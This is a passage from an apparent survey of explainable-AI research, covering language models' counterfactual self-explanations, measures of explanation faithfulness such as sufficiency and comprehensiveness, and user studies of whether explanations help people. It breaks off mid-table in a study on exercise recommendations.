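The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model wrote two edits for every combination, in separate conversations. One edit only had to change the model's answer. The other had to be the smallest edit that would do so, and its prompt included instructions for calculating the distance. The table shows averages over the seven models, with excess distance calculated only for valid edits.

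| Dataset | Valid, any edit | Excess, any edit | Valid, smallest edit | Excess, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When o3 was asked for any edit that would change its classification, its edits always worked, but they were larger than necessary by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. An excess of 0.50 is half the distance between the two most different inputs in the dataset. When asked to push a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available 46 percent of the time. That house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, so anyone could guess that it would be expensive.

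When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, o3's validity fell to between 32 and 50 percent. The low excess distances in the last column come mainly from easy cases, in which the input was already close to the decision boundary, so they are weak evidence of improvement. A better measure is the share of all cases in which a model found a nearest input with the other label. This averaged 2.9 percent with the first prompt and 14.9 percent with the second, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any dataset.

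The second kind of failure, an undersized edit, is worse for the person who gets the explanation, because it is false and would lead A to clear his debts for nothing. An oversized edit is only uninformative. Mayne and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.3, using twenty wordings of each prompt and three other distance measures, and found the same trade-off. Adding randomness to the models' answers also made little difference.

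### What holds the models back

Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 different wordings to test whether its decision boundary depended on the wording. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

Another possible cause is poor arithmetic, since a model has to compare distances to choose the smallest edit. In a separate test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house. Over 1,000 trials, o3 was always right and the two DeepSeek models were right at least 98 percent of the time. The other four models scored between 58 and 72 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Poor arithmetic may therefore explain some of the weaker models' failures, but it can't explain o3's.

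The remaining ability is predicting one's own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the reasoning texts that the larger DeepSeek model writes before it answers. The texts included comparisons of possible edits by distance, but no explicit mention of whether the model itself would label the edited inputs differently. The reasoning was about house prices in general, for example that fewer bathrooms usually mean a lower price.

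They then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict the answer it would give in a new conversation, make the edit larger or smaller accordingly, repeat this for at least five candidates and choose the smallest that worked. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The model followed the plan, but many of its predictions were wrong. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches an answer, so the 30 texts are weak evidence by themselves. The plan's failure is stronger evidence, though it comes from one model and one dataset.

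Mayne and colleagues suggest that training causes this failure because it rewards models for learning about the outside world and for giving good answers, but never for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation.

### Larger models and more human-looking edits

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, got a more favourable result with ordinary text. They asked four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models to decide either whether a film review is positive or negative, or whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Every prompt asked for a minimal edit. The table shows how often the edit changed the model's label, averaged over three prompts.

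| Model | Film reviews | Does the statement follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4% | 20% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

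Kalyvas and colleagues calculate that each doubling in size adds about 12 percentage points to this flip rate. This average is correct, but most of the gain comes from the small models. On film reviews, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters did no better than the one with 8 billion, and the two largest Qwen models were about equal. The average is therefore not a reliable way to predict how a still larger model would perform.

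The first of the three prompts asked for the edit directly, and the second asked for it in the same conversation as the original label. The third, called rationale-guided, told the model to list the words that had caused its label and then to change only words from that list. To see whether the edits looked sensible to people, the researchers calculated the share that fell within passages human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. This share averaged 40 percent with the direct prompt and 46 percent with the rationale-guided one.

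The rationale-guided edits looked more human, but Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that they were also less faithful. This holds for the models with at least 14 billion parameters, where 85 percent of the rationale-guided edits changed the label, compared with 89 percent for the direct prompt and 92 percent for the single conversation. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on film reviews, the share of edits inside marked passages rose from 43 to 60 percent, while the share that changed the label fell from 92 to 82 percent. Across all ten models, however, the rationale-guided prompt did no worse than the direct one, changing the label in 63 percent of cases against 62.

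Agreement with the annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking for the reasons first, with inconsistent results. This raised the Mistral model's validity from 0 to more than 70 percent on mathematics problems, but lowered Llama 3.3's from 90 to 47 percent on decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan.

### How far the studies conflict

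Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for the smallest edit, and between 10 and 25 percent of its edits were valid. The figure was between 82 and 96 percent when Kalyvas and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B for minimal edits. Because the two models are similar, most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what "minimal" meant in each study.

Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived the edit. They couldn't measure excess distance, because nobody knows which text with the other label is nearest to the original, and they explicitly don't claim their edits are the smallest possible. Changing "dull" to "engaging" throughout a review preserves most of the text but may move it far beyond the boundary. This edit would count as close to the original in their study, but a similar overshoot in the house data would have raised the excess distance.

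The tasks also require different knowledge. People generally agree on what makes a review positive, so a model can reverse its own label by writing what anyone would call a positive review. With house prices, a model can find the boundary only by predicting its own answer, because there is no general agreement on whether a three-bedroom house of 4,000 square feet costs more than $1.5 million. Giving one model's edits to a different model could separate the two abilities. If the edits changed the second model's label just as often, they would reflect common knowledge about reviews and provide little information about the model that wrote them.

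Results for a single model support this reading. In tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Llama 3.3's edits were valid 94 percent of the time on film reviews, 67 percent on predicting income from census data and 13 percent on mathematics.

The studies also seem to disagree about model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but the smallest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in Kalyvas and colleagues' results comes below that size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce more valid edits, but in their main table the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons between models of the same family.

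All the models in these three studies date from April 2025 or earlier, so the results don't establish how well the frontier models of 2026 can identify their own decision boundaries. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) includes a somewhat newer system, ChatGPT-5, along with Claude and a small Llama model. The models had to decide whether two database records describe the same thing and explain the decision with attribution scores and counterfactuals. None of the three models ran an explanation algorithm. Claude's explanations described its scores as rules of thumb. ChatGPT-5's explanations cited formal methods, but the researchers could not verify that it had used them. The method named in the Llama model's explanations changed from one record to the next.

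A program can still use a model's edit without trusting it. If the edit is valid but too large, the program can undo the unnecessary changes, as Growing Spheres does, and ask the model for a new label after each step. Starting from the edit that gives A all three features, it would remove the income and then the record, but keep the guarantor because removing it brings back the refusal. Every claim in the result is then based on a label the model actually gave. The program can't start from an invalid edit, so it makes sense to ask the model for any edit that works and let the program shrink it.

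### Predicting the model from its explanation

Most self-explanations are free text and don't include an altered input to test, so researchers alter the input themselves. For example, they might add a hint that favours one answer and check whether the explanation reflects the hint's effect on the decision. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses signals from such tests to train models to explain themselves more faithfully.

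A different approach tests whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines the simulatability gain as the accuracy of such predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. The paper subtracts the second accuracy because many of these answers are easy to predict from the original answer alone. It uses other language models to make the predictions, and argues that self-explanations help.

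Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared language models with people as predictors of a model's answers. They used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the human part, 28 volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

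The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of about 14 predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations therefore mainly made people more confident in predictions that were still wrong more than a third of the time.

The language models appeared to gain far more from explanations, with accuracy rising about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These models could also decline to predict, so part of the gain may come from declining less often. They matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60 percent of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for people in such a test. It made little difference whether GPT-4 and the other explained models wrote their reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards.

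The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it contained a fact they could apply directly to the follow-up question. For example, one GPT-4 explanation mentioned a programme that provides free lunches to eligible pupils, and the follow-up was about school lunches. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed. On questions that reversed an assumption of the original, accuracy was 36 percent without explanations and 40 percent with them, both below chance. This is a serious weakness for contrastive explanation, because an applicant who asks "what if I had a guarantor?" is reversing an assumption of the original case.

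Some explanations misled people. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail that didn't determine GPT-4's answer could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Explanations can also help a language model perform a task even if they don't accurately describe any decision it made. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put explanations into prompts as worked examples and measured whether four models answered new questions more accurately. They compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by another language model. On classification tasks, adding explanations often improved accuracy, and those from another language model often helped most.

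The worked examples were questions that the model had originally got wrong. For the self-explanations, Dhaini and colleagues asked the model to justify the correct answer rather than the answer it had given. On average, these justifications were more useful than the model's explanations of its wrong answers. The researchers also ranked the self-explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and used the highest-ranked ones as examples. This improved accuracy slightly on average but reduced it in some cases, and the two measures often differed on which explanations were faithful.

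## Checking that an explanation is true of the classifier

Two measures of faithfulness can give different results for the same explanation because they test different claims. Suppose the bank tells applicant A that it refused him because he has no guarantor. This could mean that he would have got the loan with a guarantor, which is true. It could also mean that the classifier refuses everyone without a guarantor, which is false, because it approved his neighbour, who has none. A tester must therefore first restate the explanation as a claim about what the classifier does with particular inputs.

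### One test for each kind of claim

| Explanation | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | This altered input gets the other class | Classify the altered input |
| Sufficient combination | These values guarantee the decision | Vary all the other features |
| Contrast | These features put the fact ahead of the foil | Remove them and measure the gap between those two classes |
| Interaction | These features do something together that they don't do separately | Compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects |

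Testing whether a counterfactual is valid takes one query, as in the flip rates for self-explanations. Testing whether it is minimal means undoing parts of the change and checking whether the decision is still different. Undoing one change at a time can miss a smaller solution. Suppose a classifier's answer depends only on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Changing three features reverses the answer, and undoing any one of those changes restores the original answer, yet a single change would have been enough. A complete test has to try every smaller group of the changes.

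The tester checks a sufficient combination the same way the deletion algorithm does, first holding the cited values fixed while varying everything else, then repeating this with each cited value in turn also allowed to vary. Testing one value at a time is enough to establish that the combination is minimal, unlike with a counterfactual.

With many features, the tester can only sample variations of the input. If 3,000 random variations all keep the decision, the tester can be 95 percent confident that exceptions make up no more than about 0.1 percent of the perturbation distribution. Solvers can find exceptions that sampling misses, as they did for anchors.

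The earlier linear classifier with classes P, Q and R shows why a contrast needs its own test. It chose P for an input with features a, b and c, and the right answer to "why P rather than Q?" is b. The table shows what happens if the tester removes a or b.

| Feature removed | Probability of P | P's share of P and Q | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.82 | P |
| a | 0.35 | 0.82 | R |
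| b | 0.37 | 0.38 | Q |

Only removing b moves the classifier towards the foil, Q. Removing a changes the decision to R but leaves P as far ahead of Q as before. A test based only on the probability of P would wrongly rank a slightly above b.

To check an interaction, the tester calculates the discrete derivative, which takes four queries. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives a fact-checking example in which the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it. If the model relies on the match, removing either occurrence should weaken the prediction about as much as removing both. The tester also has to state the values of the other features, because the result can depend on them.

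*H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, tests faithfulness by gradually removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how quickly the classifier's accuracy falls. This can confirm that the pixels matter, but not that they interact, because pixels that act independently would also pass.

Another check is whether an attribution's scores add up to the change in the classifier's output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property pass automatically. Shapley values, for example, pass even when they give a high score to an irrelevant feature.

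### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, introduced two popular faithfulness scores. Let p be the probability of the class that the classifier originally chose, x the full text and R the words that the explanation cites. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

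For example, suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. This falls to 0.3 without the cited words and to 0.85 with only the cited words. The comprehensiveness is 0.6 (0.9 − 0.3), which is good because a high value means the prediction depended on the cited words. The sufficiency is 0.05 (0.9 − 0.85), which is also good because a low value means those words were nearly enough to produce the prediction on their own. Some papers, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

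Despite its name, the sufficiency score is a much weaker test than the one for a sufficient combination. It tests only one altered input, with all the words outside the explanation removed, and doesn't test inputs where other words replace them.

An attribution ranks words but doesn't set a cut-off for which ones count as the explanation, so the tester has to choose one. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. The table shows their results for a film-review classifier. Attention is a set of weights that a network computes internally for its input words. Agreement measures how well each ranking matches passages that people marked as evidence.

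| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with people barely more than a random ranking did, but it scored best on both measures of faithfulness, which is a good reason not to use human highlights as the standard for faithfulness. The other rankings' scores should be compared with the random ranking's, because removing words at random already gives a comprehensiveness of 0.058. On a set of yes-or-no questions, where the classifier performed poorly, none of the four rankings exceeded 0.028, so the test could hardly separate them.

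The scores also depend on the classifier's confidence. Comprehensiveness can't exceed p(x), so no explanation of a decision made with a probability of 0.6 can score above 0.6. Comparisons between explanation methods are therefore fair only if they use the same classifier and inputs.

### Inputs the classifier has never seen

Both scores require the classifier to process an incomplete input, such as a review reduced to three disconnected words or a scan with black squares in it. Real inputs rarely look like this, so if the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the input.

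The resulting errors can favour one class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumour". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They call such a shift missingness bias and measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class frequencies on masked and original inputs. For example, if a classifier labels half of the original scans "healthy" but 80 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

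This bias can invalidate a test of a contrastive explanation. If masking almost any part of a scan moves the classifier towards "healthy", almost any set of pixels will seem to answer "why tumour rather than healthy?" The simplest safeguard is to check whether masking the same number of randomly chosen pixels shifts the classifier just as much. The divergence alone doesn't establish the bias, because hiding real tumours would also make "healthy" more frequent. Sridhar and colleagues therefore checked that the bias persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely.

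A developer can also exploit the difference between masked and ordinary inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a program that detects masked texts and changes the classifier's output only for them. One method's comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) notes that masking one important word after another resembles a simple adversarial attack. Even without manipulation, a large drop may therefore reveal a fragile classifier rather than a good explanation.

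The proposed remedies change the input, the model or the output:

| Remedy | What the tester does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in (ROAD) | Replaces removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours | The filling can create artefacts of its own |
| Retraining (ROAR) | Trains a new model on inputs without the cited features | The new model isn't the one that made the decision |
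| Masked fine-tuning | Trains the model on randomly masked inputs before using it | Comes too late for a model already in use |
| Recalibration (MCal) | Adjusts the model's scores on masked inputs | Assumes that masking shouldn't change the class |

Retraining has another problem when features are redundant. If two words carry the same information, the new model can learn to use the second when the first is missing, so the first will look unimportant even if the original model relied on it. The new model can also learn from the mask itself. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), ROAD's developers showed that a mask's shape can leak the class. A mask that exactly covers a bird's outline still shows that there was a bird. Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar leak in text, using a model that highlights words before classifying them. A second network, given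 only the positions of the highlights, correctly predicted 69 percent of that model's decisions on film reviews, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining by making masked texts familiar to the model in advance. During the last stage of training, they leave half of each batch of texts intact and mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. Before relying on a test, they statistically compare the model's internal activity on the test's masked texts with its activity on randomly masked ones. This can flag texts that still look unfamiliar to the model, but texts that aren't flagged may still be unfamiliar.

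The faithfulness test masks the most important words, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats until nothing is left. An explanation method passes only if this lowers the model's performance more than random masking does. In tests on 16 datasets, methods that find important words by masking them were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This approach is probably the best of the four remedies for a developer who can plan ahead, because it tests the same model that people will use.

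MCal, the method from Sridhar and colleagues, suits models that can't be retrained. It takes the model's raw class scores z for a masked input and replaces them with Wz + b, choosing the matrix W and the vector b so that the prediction matches the one for the complete input. With two classes, this means fitting only six numbers. On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias about as well as methods needing more computation, and sometimes better. But if a mask hides the whole tumour, the classifier should change its answer, and MCal is still trained to move the prediction towards the original one. Good results with MCal are therefore easier to trust when the mask leaves the relevant evidence visible.

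Unrealistic inputs are a fair way to test a guarantee meant to cover every possible input, but they are a problem when the claim is only about realistic cases.

### Classifiers with known logic

A tester can avoid some of these difficulties by trying the explanation method on a classifier whose reasons are known. The loan rule works well for this, and it has already shown one fault in Shapley values, which can give B's irrelevant income a nonzero score.

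For larger models, researchers can design the training data to teach a known rule. Madsen and colleagues describe two ways to do this, using an entirely artificial task or inserting misleading clues into real data, such as a meaningless word that appears only in positive reviews. If the model uses the clue, an explanation method that doesn't find it has failed. The tester should first confirm that the model uses it by adding and removing the word and checking whether the model's label changes.

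Passing a planted-clue test is weaker evidence than failing one. Researchers who used planted clues concluded that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a method that succeeds on one model or task may fail on another. A single planted word is also easy to find. A test of methods for explaining feature combinations should make the label depend on two words together, with neither having any effect alone.

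The same idea can test the measures themselves. *F-Fidelity* (2024) adds increasing amounts of random noise to one explanation method's output, so the correct order of the noisy versions is known in advance. Its measure recovered that order more reliably than earlier measures on images, text and time series. Random noise is probably easier to detect than a plausible mistake, such as citing the features that separate the fact from the wrong foil.

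### Why reasonable measures disagree

Even with perfect inputs and a known classifier, two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to three choices in every measure:

- Comparison: which altered inputs the tester compares with the original.
- Assessment: which response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favour.
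- Aggregation: how the results combine into one number, usually as an average.

In their notation, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment and 𝒜 the aggregation. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. Some, like comprehensiveness, reward a large change when the cited features are altered. Others, like sufficiency, reward a small change when only the remaining features are altered. A third group tests whether the attribution scores predict the size of the changes. One of these is infidelity, the average of

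(predicted change − actual change)²

where the predicted change is the sum of the altered features' scores.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a classifier with four yes-or-no features to prove that the three measures can conflict. The classifier gives the original input a score of 20, and the measures use this score instead of a probability. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness treat each attribution's top two features as the explanation.

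| Attribution for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. The first has an infidelity of zero because it exactly predicts the effect of removing one feature at a time, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1 out of 20. Keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves the most of the score, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers it the most.

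Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict only when features interact. If the score were a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the two measures would always add up to the same total, so the explanation with the higher comprehensiveness would also have the lower sufficiency.

Applicant A's refusal shows that changing only the comparisons can be enough to reverse a ranking. One explanation changes his features one at a time and scores income 0, record 0 and guarantor 1. The other uses the Shapley values, which are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 in the same order. Both use an applicant with all three features as the reference. In the table, the tester gives A some of the reference applicant's features, and a change of 1 means the refusal becomes an approval.

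| Features given to A | Actual change | Predicted from one-at-a-time scores | Predicted from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Record | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Income and record | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Record and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the tester uses only the first three rows, the one-at-a-time scores have an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.056. With all seven rows, the one-at-a-time scores have 0.143 and the Shapley values have 0.095, so the order reverses. The three-row version suits an applicant who can change only one thing, while the seven-row version suits someone who might change several, because it penalises the one-at-a-time scores for missing the combination of income and record.

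Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the classifier, but faithfulness doesn't specify which claim, so the measure has to be chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. This is convincing for their example, where the measurements were sound. But measures can also disagree because masking distorts scores, and a constructed classifier can't show how often measures conflict in practice. Their analysis covers only attributions and sets of cited features, not counterfactuals.

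American lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved reference applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the record of credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

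Ranking factors by their individual effects wouldn't always help either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, as with A's income and record. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender should choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but they don't say how it should rank joint effects. In a short letter, naming the combination seems better than ranking its factors as separate reasons.

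### A checking procedure

A tester can combine these checks in the following order:

1. Restate the explanation as a claim, with its fact, its foil if it has one, the cited features and the inputs it covers. If the wording allows two different claims, the explanation is ambiguous and no score can settle whether it is true.
2. Try the method on a classifier with known logic. If it misses the planted reason, the method or its settings are unsuitable for that kind of logic.
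3. Run the direct test for the claim on the real classifier. An invalid counterfactual is false advice. An exception to a sufficient combination means that a condition is missing. If removing the cited features moves the decision towards a class other than the foil, the explanation answers a different question. If the effects of an alleged interaction simply add up, its members are separate reasons.
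4. Test smaller versions of the explanation. If one still passes, the original is true but includes something unnecessary.
5. Repeat any masking test with the same number of randomly chosen features. If the effect is about as large, either the explanation is no better than chance or the classifier is reacting to the mask.
6. Repeat the test with other realistic replacement values. If the result changes, the explanation holds only for a particular reference, which it should name.
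7. Compare sufficiency with comprehensiveness. If removing the cited features changes the decision but keeping them alone doesn't preserve it, they need other features to work, like A's missing guarantor. If keeping them alone preserves the decision but removing them doesn't change it, another combination also secures the result, as for an applicant who has a guarantor as well as a steady income and a clean record.

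## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation that passes all these checks is true of the classifier, but readers may still misunderstand it or have no use for it. Testing for these problems requires an experiment with people. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations. Only 21 percent of the papers included any test with users, and about 7 percent tested the specific properties their proposed method was meant to have.

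### Five meanings of "help"

User studies measure at least five outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others.

| Outcome | Question | Possible test with the loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Can people tell what the classifier will do? | Show a new applicant and ask for the classifier's decision |
| Assisted decisions | Do people decide better while using it? | Loan officers see its recommendation, then make their own decision |
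| Learning | Do people decide better afterwards without it? | The same officers later decide alone |
| Error rejection | Do people notice when it is wrong? | Count how often officers follow a wrong recommendation |
| Opinion | Do people like or trust the explanation? | Questionnaire |

An officer who can predict a faulty classifier perfectly will still repeat its mistakes if she follows it. Another officer may make good decisions by copying a good classifier, but learn nothing. Which outcome matters depends on who is using the explanation. Applicant A mainly needs to predict what the classifier would do with a different application. A bank that relies on its officers to catch the classifier's mistakes needs explanations that help them do so.

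### Predicting the next decision

Warren and colleagues tested how well people could predict the answers of an imaginary app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features: units drunk, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full. The 127 participants first guessed the app's answer for 40 people, and after each guess they saw the correct answer with an explanation. They then judged 40 more people without feedback or explanations.

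One group got counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group got causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit.

Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 percent of the time, the causal group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. That is about 51, 49 and 47 correct answers out of 80, compared with about 40 from guessing. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. The published effect size for that difference is 0.22 standard deviations, but the published averages and standard deviations imply more than 0.5.

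The study doesn't show whether counterfactual explanations are better than causal ones. With about 42 people per group, it would probably fail to detect a real difference as small as the one observed. The counterfactual explanations also contained more information. Telling readers that 3 units would have been legal gives them a value on each side of the limit, while the causal explanation gives them only one value.

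Participants were more accurate about the two categorical features, gender and stomach fullness, than about the three continuous ones. Whichever explanation they got, they improved on the categorical features between the two phases but not on the continuous ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values may matter more than the type of feature, since drinking time had 60 values in the materials and gender had two. They recommend that methods take this into account, for example by advising a customer to improve her credit score from "bad" to "good" instead of from 3.4 to 4.6.

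The advice is sensible, but the researchers' choice of cases may explain much of the result. They tested a feature only with cases where changing that feature alone would reverse the app's answer. The usual formula gives women a higher alcohol level than men for the same amount of drink, so in every case chosen to test gender, the women should have been over the limit and the men under it. A participant who noticed this could get all of those cases right. No equally simple rule works for drinking time or weight, because the cut-off for each depends on the other features.

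In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared two contrastive styles, rules and examples, in a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. With the loan classifier, B might be given the rule that applicants without a guarantor also need a clean record, or shown the example of her neighbour who had one. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, rules were better than examples at helping people identify the feature that had decided the app's advice. But knowing which feature mattered in one case isn't enough to know where the boundary lies in the next, and neither style helped people predict the correct dose better than those who got no explanation.

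### Giving users control of the search

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested whether people learn more from a tool like DiCE when they choose its settings themselves, such as which features it may change. The participants were 64 students, most of whom had no experience with explanation methods.

The students had half an hour to work out how a classifier used five features, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected its decision. The labels had no meaning, so the students couldn't rely on what they already knew about loans or medicine. They could choose any of ten cases and generate sets of ten counterfactuals for it as often as they liked. The search settings stayed fixed for one group, and the program changed them at random for every set for another. The third group controlled them with sliders.

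| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Cases selected plus sets generated | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students answered test questions about which features mattered, what the classifier would decide in new cases and which change would reverse a decision. The group with sliders explored the most but understood no more than the other groups, and found the work harder and more frustrating. On average, these students excluded a third of the features from the search, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to make the task manageable.

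With about 21 students per group, the study could probably have detected only a very large difference in understanding. All three groups also scored well, perhaps because the classifier was so simple. Every group saw counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations contributed to the scores. Still, the extra effort is a good reason to start with sensible default settings and let people change them only when they have a specific question.

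Showing people several counterfactuals may help them more than giving them more control. Kölmel and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues in which people who saw several counterfactuals understood the system better and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. This result supports telling A about both of his options.

### Learning from the mistake people usually make

The best evidence that a contrast can teach people something comes from *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 628 American adults chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. For example, Natalie is 62, isn't very active, likes indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates for her, but many people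 would choose resistance training.

The researchers predicted such choices with a linear model fitted to answers they had collected from other people without expert knowledge. A second linear model, fitted to an exercise expert's choices, provided the AI's correct recommendations. The program compared fact and foil by subtracting their scores, as described earlier, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences. In Natalie's case, the explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

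The experiment had five groups:

- No AI: participants worked alone.
- One-sided: the AI gave its recommendation and all the reasons for it.
- Predicted foil: the AI compared its recommendation with the choice that "many people" would make, according to the model of human answers.
- Random foil: the explanation looked the same, but the program picked the alternative at random.
- Own choice as foil: participants chose an exercise first, and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice.

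Everyone completed five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever support their group received, then five more alone. The researchers measured learning by performance on the last five tasks, adjusted for performance on the first five.

| Group | Correct afterwards, without AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | |
| One-sided | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
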